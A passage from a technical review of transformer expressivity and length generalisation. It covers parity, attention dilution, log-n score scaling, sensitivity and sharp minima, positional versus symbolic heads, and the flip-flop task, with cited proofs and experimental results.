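The proof starts from the formula for attention, in which each head outputs a ratio at the last position. Once the last bit is fixed, every other bit contributes one separate term to the numerator and one to the denominator, so neither contains products of bits. A feedforward network of fixed size can only use these ratios to check a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree. Daniel Kane proved that flipping a randomly chosen bit rarely changes the outcome of such checks. Averaged over all strings of length n, only about √n of the n possible flips change the outcome, up to a power of log n, whereas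 every flip changes the parity.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on how fast the network must grow with the number of bits, n. In *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, Hsu (2026) considers h heads followed by a ratio of polynomials of degree at most p, and proves that hp must be at least n/4. The product must therefore be at least 3 for ten bits and at least 250 for a thousand. Longer value vectors do not lower this bound. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) gives an exact limit for a linear readout, where k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1.

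This is consistent with the one-layer counter, whose table grows with the length of the sequence. But a network trained on 40-bit sequences stays the same size when it receives 400 bits.

### An exact solution with two layers

Adding a second layer removes the need for growth. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes parity correctly at every length. The network reads the answer from an extra token at position 0. Each position i has two position codes, i/n and cos(iπ), where n is the number of bits plus one for the extra token, and cos(iπ) is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

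The network works as follows:

1. One head in the first layer attends evenly to all positions. It gives every position the average k/n, and also 1/n, which it gets by averaging a value that is 1 at the extra token and 0 elsewhere.
2. The feedforward network at each position compares i/n with k/n. It uses three ReLU units, which compute max(0, k − i − 1), max(0, k − i) and max(0, k − i + 1), each divided by n. Adding the outer two and subtracting twice the middle one gives 1/n if i = k, and 0 otherwise.
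3. In the second layer, the extra token looks for the marked position with two heads. One puts more weight on odd positions and the other on even positions. The network subtracts the second head's output from the first's, so the result is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

For n = 10 and k = 3, the comparison in step 2 looks like this, leaving out the common factor of 1/10:

| Position i | max(0, k − i − 1) | max(0, k − i) | max(0, k − i + 1) | Result |
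|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network uses positions here to determine whether the count of 1s is odd or even, not to track the order of the bits. Each position compares its index with the count, and the position code cos(iπ) provides the alternation between odd and even that a fixed readout could not produce. Because each position makes only one comparison, three ReLU units are enough at any length.

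This also helps explain why parity can require positional encodings even though order is irrelevant to it, which Bhattamishra and colleagues found surprising. When a string contains only ones, computing its parity means determining whether its length is even, which a network with only a causal mask and no start marker cannot do.

Chiang and Cholak implemented their network and found that it classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly.

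### Correct answers with almost no confidence

The network's final score, when n is even, is

s = (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c)/n²

where the constant c sets how strongly the two heads in the second layer prefer their positions. The sign of s is always right, but its size shrinks with the square of the length. One factor of 1/n comes from the mark at position k, and the other from averaging over n positions to find it.

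The network converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), that the number of ones is odd. With c = 1 and k odd, s is about 0.015 for n = 10, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.504. For n = 1,000, s is about 0.0000015 and the probability is 0.5000004.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification, measures this lack of confidence. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so it is 0 bits when that probability is always 1 and 1 bit when it is always 1/2. The network's cross-entropy is about 0.989 bits for n = 10, and it differs from 1 by about a millionth for n = 1,000. A larger c barely helps, because tanh(c) never exceeds 1. Multiplying s by a fixed factor raises the confidence at short lengths but doesn't stop it from falling at longer ones.

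Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, had shown that something like this must happen. With soft attention and fixed weights, changing one input symbol other than the last changes the output at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. Attention scores stay within a fixed range, so no position can receive more than order 1/n of the attention. The changed symbol can greatly change the vector at its own position but changes the others by only about 1/n. The next layer gives the one large change a weight of order 1/n and averages the small ones, so the total effect is again of order 1/n.

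Flipping one bit turns any odd string into an even one, so the model's outputs for odd and even strings must move closer together as strings get longer. Hahn proves that the model's cross-entropy on parity approaches chance level.

A network can satisfy Hahn's bound and still never make a mistake, because the bound limits how far apart two outputs are, not which side of the decision boundary they fall on. In the two-layer construction, the scores of odd and even strings differ by 4 tanh(c)/n², which is well within a bound of order 1/n but never zero. Hahn did not claim a limit on accuracy for soft attention, and explained that proving limits as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

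Hahn's result for hard attention, the early impossibility proof mentioned in the first section, is stronger. If every head attends to a single position, one can fix a small share of the bits so that they attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, so the network must get some strings wrong. Chiang and Cholak avoid this by averaging over all positions.

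Layer normalisation can prevent this loss of confidence. This standard component shifts each vector to mean zero and divides it by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0, even a tiny vector is scaled up to the same size as a large one. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that keeps only s and −s, which normalisation then rescales to a fixed size without changing their signs. The cross-entropy can then be arbitrarily low at every length.

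Implementations use a positive ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the value in Chiang and Cholak's training experiments, the division can enlarge a vector at most about 316 times. Hahn's bound then applies again, and the cross-entropy of the hand-built network still rises towards 1 bit.

### Constructions with fixed position codes

Another drawback of the code i/n for length generalisation is that each position's code changes with the length of the input. Position 5, for example, has the code 0.5 in a string of length 10 and 0.005 in one of length 1,000. With a causal mask, most positions also do not have access to the length.

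*A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer network. The position codes are fixed, and they are chosen so that their average over the first n positions equals whatever function of n the network needs. For example, the codes 1, 7, 19, 37, ... have the average n² at every length n. The first three add up to 27, so their average is 9. A head that spreads its attention evenly can therefore compute functions of the length from codes that do not depend on it. The network uses these values to concentrate its attention on position k and read off whether that position is odd or even. The construction works only without a causal mask, and the paper gives no limit on how fast the codes must grow.

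The four-layer network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues works with or without a mask, uses ordinary soft attention, and needs no layer normalisation. Its attention also concentrates on position k, and its position codes grow only polynomially. Its intermediate result stays close to +1 or −1 at long lengths, so its confidence does not fall. Hahn's bound does not prevent this, because the growing codes let attention scores grow with the length.

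So a single set of weights can compute parity at every length, under fairly realistic assumptions. But training seems unlikely to find these weights. One of the position codes in the four-layer network is i¹⁰, where i is the position. At position 1,000 this code is 10³⁰, and the weights have to balance such numbers precisely enough to single out one position.

### Average sensitivity

Hahn's bound can't fully explain why parity is difficult. It applies equally to reporting the first bit of a string, where one flip also changes the answer, yet transformers learn that task well. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, look instead at how many of the bits affect the answer.

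The sensitivity of a function f at a string x, written s(x, f), is the number of bits in x that would change the answer if one flipped them one at a time. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n:

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f)

Take majority on three bits. Flipping one bit of 000 or 111 never changes the answer. In each of the other six strings, flipping either of the two matching bits does. The average sensitivity is therefore 12/8 = 1.5, compared with 3 for parity. The gap widens quickly with length:

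| Task | Average sensitivity | At 1,001 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 1,001 |
| Majority | proportional to √n | about 25 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin first show what a sensitive function demands of the weights. They define the blowup as the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which layer normalisation enlarges a vector. They then prove that

C · (average of blowup²) ≥ asₙ(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

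where H is the number of heads and C depends on the size of the weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly as √n, so longer strings need larger weights or more enlargement. For majority and the first bit it does not grow.

### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin's main theorem is about how much a transformer's output changes when its weights are slightly off. They add a random vector of length ρ to the weights and average the squared change in output over all strings of length n. They call this average the sharpness. A minimum of the training loss is sharp if a small step away from it changes the outputs a lot.

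The theorem covers transformers whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and whose vectors have more than 12 components per layer of depth. As n grows without bound, and ρ then shrinks towards zero, the sharpness stays at least as large as

asₙ/(2n) − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the width)

If the outputs are exactly +1 or −1, the factor of 2 disappears. For parity, asₙ/n is always 1, so the sharpness is close to 1 in a wide network. A model that outputs 0 for every string has a squared error of 1. For majority, asₙ/n is about 0.025 at 1,001 bits and falls towards zero, so the theorem sets no minimum sharpness.

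Any error in the weights, however small, can be expected to ruin the answers beyond some length. A network could therefore have weights very close to a perfect solution, pass every test at the trained lengths, and still fail on longer strings.

In the proof, a network that computes a sensitive function on long strings has to use layer normalisation to enlarge very small differences, which requires vectors with very little variance. A random change to the weights usually adds variance, so normalisation no longer enlarges the differences enough.

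Chiang and Cholak's construction shows another way small errors grow with length. One weight in the first layer multiplies the value of each 1 in the input, and it should be exactly 1. If it is 1.002, the layer outputs 1.002k/n instead of k/n. With 5 ones, the target position becomes 5.01 instead of 5, which is harmless. With 500 ones, it becomes 501 instead of 500, and the answer flips. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight, cross-entropy and accuracy swung up and down so rapidly that gradient descent would have trouble finding the correct value even from nearby.

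### Measuring sharpness

Hahn and Rofin tested their theory on transformers without a causal mask. They trained a separate model for each length from 4 to 30 on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, with ten random starting points each. They kept only the runs that fitted the task closely. They measured sharpness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights.

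The parity models' sharpness rose steadily with length. Sharpness on the other three tasks was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. The parity models also needed larger weights or more enlargement at greater lengths, as the inequality predicts.

The course of training also fits the theory. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped suddenly and the sharpness rose steeply at the same moment. The sharpness fell somewhat with further training but did not return to zero.

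Hahn and Rofin also tested whether transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions when several fit the training data. They generated random functions of ten bits and trained a transformer on the outputs for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The transformer's outputs on all 1,024 strings formed a function with lower average sensitivity than the original. When they trained new transformers on both functions in full, the learned function led to less sharp minima than the original.

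These experiments support the link between sensitivity and sharpness, but they do not test length generalisation directly, since each model was given strings of only one length. The theorem concerns very long strings and does not predict the length at which a given model should fail. It also describes the loss around a solution, not the path training takes. A model that fails on longer strings may never have been near a general solution. It may instead have learned something like a table of totals, which stops working at longer lengths for a simpler reason.

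### Training results since 2020

Early experiments showed both kinds of failure. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers to predict, after each symbol, which symbols could come next. For parity, this requires knowing whether the count so far is even. A string counted as wrong if any prediction in it was wrong. The best transformer got 68.7% of strings right at trained lengths and 0.0% at longer ones, while an LSTM got 100% at both. The transformers had at most four layers and vectors of at most 32 components, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

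In 2022, Chiang and Cholak tried to give training a better chance by using transformers with the same number of layers and heads, and the same position codes, as their exact solution. With the right weights, these models could compute parity, but they failed to learn it under any of the many settings the researchers tried.

Later results differ on whether transformers can learn parity at all:

| Experiment | Year | Labels | Trained lengths | Longer strings |
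|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | 2020 | every position | 68.7% | 0.0% |
| Chiang and Cholak | 2022 | one per string | failure | no result |
| Liu and colleagues | 2022 | every position | over 99% in the best run | sharp drop |
| Hahn and Rofin | 2024 | one per string | success in some runs, up to 30 bits | no result |
| Altabaa and colleagues | 2026 | one per string | failure even at 8 bits | failure |

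Labels at every position probably make parity easier to learn, but they can't explain all the results. Hahn and Rofin's models learned parity of up to 30 bits from one label per string, while Altabaa and colleagues' models failed at eight bits. The two groups used different masks and positional encodings, and Hahn and Rofin excluded runs that did not converge. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters.

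Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. None solved parity at 128 bits, so the difficulty is not limited to small models trained from scratch.

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories and suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real cause, because their models could not fit even the training data. That is plausible, but a theorem about arbitrarily long strings can't establish why training fails on eight bits.

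Better evidence comes from a variant of parity in which only a few fixed positions count, and the model has to discover which ones. The task's average sensitivity equals the number of relevant positions, regardless of string length. The same four-layer transformer that failed on ordinary parity learned this version, although at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each length from 64 bits up. In the length tests, at least one model also solved it at every length up to 256.

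## Reading one chosen position

A network can solve parity by averaging over all positions, but many constructions also need a head that reads exactly one position. The doubling network reads the position a fixed distance back, the memory reads the latest write, and the four-layer parity network reads position k. On a longer input, such a head can fail in two ways. It may give the highest score to the wrong position, or it may give the right position the highest score but too small a share of the attention, and sharper attention repairs only the second failure.

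### How a fixed lead gets diluted

Suppose the target's score is D higher than the score of every other position. The part that all the scores share cancels in the softmax, which leaves

weight of the target = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

Every extra position adds 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. For D = 5, e^D is about 148, so the target gets about 0.75 of the attention at n = 50, half at n = 149 and 0.03 at n = 5,000. To keep 0.75 at 5,000 positions, the lead D would have to be 9.6. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required lead by about 2.3.

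Chiang and Cholak propose multiplying all the scores by log n. The lead becomes D log n, and e^(D log n) is the same as n^D, so

weight of the target = n^D / (n^D + n − 1)

As n grows, the weight approaches 1 if D is greater than 1, and 1/2 if D is exactly 1. If D is less than 1, the weight still falls to zero, but more slowly. The table compares an unscaled head with two scaled heads, whose leads after scaling are 5 and 3 at 50 positions.

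| Head | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 5, no scaling | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Lead of 5 at n = 50, scaled by log n | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Lead of 3 at n = 50, scaled by log n | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Scaling keeps a head focused on its target in longer inputs only if the head gives that target more than about half of its attention at the trained length.

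### FIRST: does the string begin with a 1?

Chiang and Cholak tested this on a task they call FIRST, which asks whether a string of bits begins with a 1. It is about as simple as state tracking can be, because the first bit sets the state and no later bit changes it. The task's average sensitivity is 1 at every length, so sensitivity gives no reason to expect transformers to struggle with it.

Each model had a position code that marks position 1. The models were trained on strings of about 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits and tested on strings of 1,000 bits. They learned the task easily but made mistakes on the long strings, and the model trained on 10-bit strings was hardly better than guessing. Models trained on shorter strings gave less attention to the first position in the test.

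A simplified model explains the mistakes. Suppose one head gives the first bit an attention score D higher than every other bit's, and each 1 has the value 1/2 and each 0 the value −1/2. If a string of n bits is a 1 followed only by zeros, the first bit contributes e^D/2 to the weighted sum and the zeros together contribute −(n − 1)/2. The answer is right only if D is greater than log(n − 1). A head with D = 5 is therefore right on every string of up to 149 bits and wrong on some longer ones.

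Random strings usually need a smaller lead, because the ones and zeros after the first bit mostly cancel. Their total is typically about √(n − 1)/2 rather than (n − 1)/2. A lead just large enough to classify every 10-bit string correctly would do the same for about 61% of random 1,000-bit strings, fairly close to what Chiang and Cholak observed.

They also built an exact solution for FIRST by hand, in which every position except the first has the value zero. Dilution then lowers the network's confidence but cannot change its answer. Training is unlikely to find this solution, because random starting weights leave few vector components at exactly zero.

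With scores multiplied by log n, models trained at each of the four lengths reached perfect accuracy on 1,000 bits. The same change slightly improved English-to-Vietnamese translation. Models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones improved from 11.4 to 12.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. When the training and test sentences had similar lengths, scaling made no significant difference.

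### Why dilution affects every softmax head eventually

As in Hahn's argument about parity, dilution occurs whenever the scores stay within a fixed range, even if the competitors' scores differ. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that no position can then get more than e^δ/n of the attention, where δ is the width of the range and n is the number of positions.

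They then show that the scores in a transformer stay within fixed bounds if the inputs come from a finite set of vectors. Each attention output is a weighted average of the values, so it stays within the region that contains them. The feedforward networks are continuous, so they map one bounded region to another. The queries and keys therefore remain bounded however many layers there are, and so do their dot products.

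The theorem therefore does not apply to some transformers. Position codes that grow without limit, as in the four-layer parity network, break its assumption about the inputs, and scaling attention scores by log n breaks its bound on the scores. RoPE breaks neither, because rotating a vector does not make it longer.

To find out how large δ is in practice, Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's Gemma models. The average difference between a head's highest and lowest score was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter model. At 4,000 tokens, a head with a difference of 5.7 can give a single token at most about 7% of its attention. But the heads varied widely, and the largest difference in the smaller model was 14.8, enough to put more than 99% on one token. The theorem guarantees that such a head will also lose its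 focus, but only on inputs of millions of tokens.

Their main experiment trained a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report one of its features. Accuracy fell steadily as the sets grew:

| Items | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| Softmax with adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

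The second row comes from a fix that sharpens a head's attention when it is too spread out. The gains were statistically significant but small. One reason is that, besides diluting attention, a larger set drawn from the same distribution contains more items close to the maximum, so the head is more likely to give the highest score to the wrong one. Perfectly sharp attention would then put all its weight on that wrong item, and Veličković and colleagues warn that making attention this sharp lowers accuracy.

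### What scaling by log n leaves unrepaired

The factor log n is right when the target's lead stays the same and all the competitors score well below the target. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), derives it for a simplified model of attention. With less scaling, all the tokens' vectors collapse to a single direction, and with more, each token attends only to itself and gets no information from the others. They see this as justifying the logarithmic factor in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, and in Alibaba's Qwen models.

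Other arrangements of the scores need other factors. According to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026), the factor depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the highest score, and can range from √(log n) to (log n)². *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) considers random keys on a sphere, which can fall arbitrarily close to the query as their number grows. The factor is then n^(2/(d−1)), where d is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, it grows in proportion to n. In 65 dimensions, it grows by only about 15% from n = 50 to n = 5,000, much less than log n does.

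Constructions for state tracking often rely on attention scores in which the gap between the highest and the next highest shrinks as the sequence grows. In the memory from the second section, for example, this is the gap between the latest write and the one before it. The flip-flop task has the same problem because it requires choosing the latest of several matching items.

Long-context tests also suggest that sharper attention is not enough for state tracking. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a scaling factor that grows logarithmically with position helped a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers find a sentence hidden in a long text, and it helped more than a constant factor of 1.5. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), logarithmic scaling raised one model's accuracy at about 16,000 tokens from 92% to 98% when it had to find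 one of several similar items. Accuracy rose only from 17% to 19% on variable tracking, the task closest to state tracking of those tested.

### Finding the right bit

A model also has to identify which position to read. Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) argue in *Your Context Is Not an Array* that transformers fail at this step. Their random-access hypothesis is that language models learn to find tokens by content, such as the name a pronoun refers to, but don't learn to find them by position, such as "the 23rd token", in a way that extends to longer inputs.

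They tested the hypothesis on parity with a scratchpad, so that no single step had to process the whole string. In the standard layout, the model reads all the bits and then writes the running parities in order. Computing each parity is a trivial combination of the previous parity, which the model has just written, and the next bit, which it has to find in the input. They fine-tuned three pretrained language models with 350 to 560 million parameters on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on up to 60. With the standard layout, the models did little better on longer strings than with no scratchpad.

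Ebrahimi and colleagues then changed only the layout. When each parity directly followed its bit, the next bit was always the latest token, so the model didn't have to search for it. Accuracy was perfect up to 60 bits.

Liu and colleagues also placed each state directly after its bit, but their scratchpad did not help until they added a recency bias. They trained their models from random weights, while Ebrahimi and colleagues used models pretrained on ordinary text, where nearby tokens matter most. That pretraining may have supplied the bias that Liu and colleagues had to add.

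#### What the attention maps showed

Ebrahimi and colleagues mapped which tokens influenced each output when a model trained on up to 20 bits processed 40. They multiplied each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which measures a token's influence through all the layers together, rather than plotting attention weights directly. On these maps, a correct solution would produce two diagonal lines, one for the current bit and one for the previous parity. With the standard layout, the line for the current bit appeared for the first 20 outputs and broke up immediately afterwards.

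The sudden break at the longest trained length suggests that the model had learned where bits 1 to 20 are and had no rule for bit 21. Dilution would reduce attention to the target gradually. With a lead of 5, going from 40 tokens to 80 lowers the target's weight from 0.79 to 0.65.

The first 20 outputs also hint at how the model locates each bit. In a string of n bits, the model predicts each parity from the token exactly n positions after the relevant bit. For 40 bits that distance is 40, which never occurred in training. Since the model still found the first 20 bits, it probably located them by counting from the start of the string, not by looking back a learned distance.

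#### Markers that restore the search by content

In another experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the standard layout but put a random English word before each bit and the same word before the matching parity. They drew new words for every string. The model could now search by content, finding the next bit by looking for the earlier copy of the current word. Accuracy was again perfect up to 60 bits, even when the model had to write the words in the scratchpad itself. The influence map had a nearly perfect diagonal well beyond the 20th bit.

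Four other kinds of marker failed on longer strings, which helps to rule out other explanations:

| Marker | Why it might have helped | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The same "#" before every bit | extra tokens give the model room to compute | nothing links a parity to its bit |
| Random words that don't match | every bit becomes distinguishable | nothing links a parity to its bit |
| Ten colour names in a repeating cycle | matching words link parities to bits | several bits have the same colour |
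| The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on | each number identifies one bit | numbers above 20 never occurred in training |

The numbers are the most interesting case because they are effectively absolute positions written as text, and they fail even though they match perfectly. Random words avoid this problem because the model sees every word in the pool during training and no word is tied to a particular position.

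Markers did not help models that started from random weights, even with twice as much training. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that using a marker takes two steps, finding the matching word and then reading the token next to it, and that the second step extends to longer inputs only after pretraining on text. Their hypothesis therefore has good evidence in pretrained models that write out intermediate states. That evidence does little to explain why a transformer that answers in one pass gets parity wrong, a case they deliberately set aside.

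### Telling the model where to look

Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, solved the same search problem by fixing in advance which positions the model can attend to. They trained an encoder-decoder transformer, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output, to produce running parities. They added a bias to the attention scores that is 0 inside a narrow window and minus infinity everywhere else. When the model writes parity i, it can attend only to the outputs just before that parity and the input bits next to position i.

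| Model | 6 digits | 10 digits | 60 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity, no bias | 29.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Running parity, window | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Running parity, window, no positional encoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lengths are in decimal digits, but the model received the numbers in binary, so it trained on inputs of about 20 bits and still worked on inputs of about 200. An output counted as correct only if every parity in it was right.

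The window removes both failures. It keeps the number of tokens competing for attention constant, so attention is not diluted, and it slides along with the output, so the model does not have to search for the right tokens. The window contains only the previous state and the next input, which is all that a recurrent model gets. The experiment shows that attention can update the state reliably when it is given the right two tokens. But Duan and colleagues could design the window only because they knew which tokens the update needed.

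They also developed an automatic version. It takes the attention patterns of a model that works at trained lengths, averages them along diagonals and other straight lines, extends those lines to longer inputs, and trains a new model with the result as a bias. The new model was 99.8% accurate on 60-digit addition, compared with 0% for an ordinary transformer. The method does not solve parity, because it needs a model that already succeeds at trained lengths, and their transformer without a window did not.

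### Positional and symbolic heads

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference between searching by position and searching by content exactly, by what happens to a head's scores when earlier tokens swap positions. Suppose a head gives the scores 4, 1, 1 to "red", "blue", "green", and the first two words are then swapped. A positional head still gives 4 to the first position, where "blue" now is, while a symbolic head gives 4 to the second, where "red" now is.

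If a head's scores on an input depend on neither the word nor its position, they must all be equal. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version of this for heads that come close to ignoring both, showing that the variance of the scores is at most the sum of the head's average squared deviations from the two behaviours. Any head that focuses on something must therefore depart from at least one of them.

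They then prove which behaviour two simple tasks require of a one-layer transformer with one head:

- In the index task, the input ends with a number j and the answer is the symbol at position j. A symbolic head cannot solve it. A positional head using RoPE with a single angle can, for any fixed length.
- In the retrieval task, the input is a list of symbols paired with numbers, and the answer is the pair that contains a given symbol. A symbolic head can solve it. A positional head cannot, provided the rest of the network is too simple to compensate.

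Reading "bit 23" is an index task, and the random words of Ebrahimi and colleagues turn it into a retrieval task.

RoPE rotates different parts of each query and key at different speeds. Urrutia and colleagues found that heads in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models behave symbolically on the slowly rotating parts, where distance hardly changes the attention score, and positionally on faster ones. On the fastest parts, some heads scored high on both the symbolic and positional measures, and their attention was nearly uniform, as the theorem requires.

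#### Why positional reading gets harder with length

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, work out how much the target can lead by in each case. Their positional head gives every key the same direction, and turns the query for "m places back" in advance so that RoPE lines it up with the key at that distance. The score at distance t is then

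cos((t − m)θ)

where θ is the angle per position. The target scores 1 and its neighbours score cos θ, so a small angle leaves a small lead. A large angle soon goes round the full circle and comes back close to where it started, which gives some wrong position almost the same score.

No angle avoids both problems. If we divide the circle into n equal arcs and mark the n + 1 angles 0, θ, 2θ, ..., nθ, two of them must share an arc. Some number of steps between 1 and n therefore brings the rotation within 2π/n of a whole number of turns. The target's score exceeds that of the position that many steps away by at most about 2π²/n², which is 0.07 for 17 tokens and 0.00003 for 850. Scaling the scores by log n isn't enough, because they would have to grow roughly as n² log n.

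A symbolic head can do better because its lead depends on how far apart the symbols are rather than how far apart the positions are. With no rotation, the lead is the same at every length. These bounds apply to heads with a single angle. A real RoPE head combines many angles, which together can distinguish positions that a single angle cannot.

#### Length tests

To test the prediction, Urrutia and colleagues trained a 12-layer RoPE transformer with one head per layer on each of two puzzles. In the number puzzle, each number says how many places to jump back, and the model has to follow up to four jumps. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair of letters, and the second letter names the earlier pair to jump to. Training sequences had 17 tokens. The researchers made longer test sequences by adding irrelevant symbols to the front, which changed neither the answer nor the length of any jump.

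The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, while the number model barely worked beyond the training length. Every jump in the number puzzle had a familiar distance, so unfamiliar distances to the target cannot explain this failure. The added symbols caused it by competing for attention. They also competed for attention in the letter puzzle, so ordinary dilution does not explain why the two models performed differently.

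The theory is better at predicting which puzzle is harder than at predicting the lengths at which models fail. For the angle the paper takes from the trained letter model, the bound on the symbolic lead reaches zero at about 290 tokens, but the model still worked at 850.

Large language models showed the same difference on puzzles with a single jump. With reasoning switched off, GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all scored below 50% on the number puzzle at 32 tokens and below 10% at 100. On the letter puzzle, they all scored above 88% at 32 tokens and above 65% at 100.

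Both puzzles test a component of state tracking rather than the full task, because most tokens have no effect on the answer. A transformer that tracks state by looking back fixed distances, as the doubling network does, depends on the kind of reading that got worse fastest.

### Positional encodings as repairs

If reading by position is the problem, a better position encoding might solve it. Researchers have tried many encodings, but mostly on tasks other than state tracking.

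ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the query and the key. This prevents dilution because distant competitors add little to the total. With a penalty of 0.5 per position, the exponentials of competitors with equal scores sum to at most 1 + e^(−0.5) + e^(−1) + ... times that of one unpenalized score, or about 2.5 times, however long the input is. But the same penalty lowers the score of a target 40 positions back by 20, so the head can hardly read it. ALiBi therefore works as a soft window on recent tokens, which suits a scratchpad where each parity follows its bit but not one where all the bits come first.

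Coupled position labels give the same position number to tokens that belong together. *Position Coupling* does this for digits with the same place value in an addition. Its models were trained on numbers of up to 30 digits and work on numbers of 200 digits. The labels serve the same purpose as matching words, but the designer has to know which tokens match.

| Encoding | State tracking | Other tasks |
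|---|---|---|
| APE with random offsets | parity and nested brackets: much better than without offsets, but not perfect (Liu and colleagues) | |
| RoPE | parity with the bits first: fails on longer strings (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | addition: 100% at 6 digits, 0% at 10 (Duan and colleagues) |
| ALiBi | parity with the bits first: fails on longer strings (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | addition: 0% even at 6 digits (Duan and colleagues) |
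| NoPE | parity and nested brackets: better than standard encodings, but not perfect (Liu and colleagues) | best overall on ten mostly arithmetic and reasoning tasks (Kazemnejad and colleagues) |
| Coupled labels | matching words, a similar idea: perfect on parity up to 60 bits (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | addition: from 30 digits to 200 (*Position Coupling*) |

Changing the position encoding has barely helped transformers compute parity without a scratchpad. Duan and colleagues cite two large studies that tested models on strings longer than those seen in training, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The best of five encodings, including RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE, reached 52.0% in one study, and randomised positions reached 52.6% in the other. Random offsets helped much more in Liu and colleagues' experiments, possibly because their models also received the correct state at every position during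 training. StateBench, covered in a later section, compares RoPE and NoPE directly on state tracking.

Attention is also limited because it averages values. If every letter has the same value, no encoding of the attention scores can change the result. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters and then stop. On strings that repeat a single letter, models with NoPE, RoPE, ALiBi, a variant of ALiBi with hard windows, and sine-wave codes all averaged below 26% near the longest trained length. RoPE and ALiBi change how much attention each letter gets, but if the letters all have the same value, the model can't tell from the average how far the copy has got.

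Guo and colleagues therefore rotated the values instead of the queries and keys, so that what a head reads from a position also contains the distance to that position. They used rotations that repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions, which together distinguish 5,005 distances. A two-layer model trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters copied strings of up to about 5,000 almost perfectly. Just beyond 5,005, its accuracy on strings of varied letters collapsed, because two positions 5,005 apart get the same rotations. When they applied the same rotations to the queries and keys instead, the model copied no string of 2,000 letters correctly. On repeated letters, it got every letter right but failed to stop.

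## Flip-flop: recalling the latest write

In the number and letter puzzles, a head could find its target by position or by content. In the flip-flop task it needs both, because the target is the most recent symbol of a certain kind.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, turned the task into a test for language models. They had also written the paper on shortcut constructions. A flip-flop string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w writes the next bit to a one-bit memory, i marks the next bit as irrelevant, and r reads the memory, so the bit after it must equal the latest one written. For example:

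w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 i 1 r ?

The missing bit is 0, because the latest w comes just before a 0.

The flip-flop automaton has two states and three updates: write 0, write 1 and do nothing. The order of two writes matters, and no later update can undo a write. Liu and colleagues point out that no smaller monoid has both properties. With the instructions fixed, the answer depends on only one written bit, so the task lacks the high sensitivity that makes parity difficult.

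A two-layer transformer can solve the task at any fixed length. Its first layer marks the bits that follow a w, and its second layer recalls the latest of them, using the memory from the constant-depth constructions.

### Content against recency

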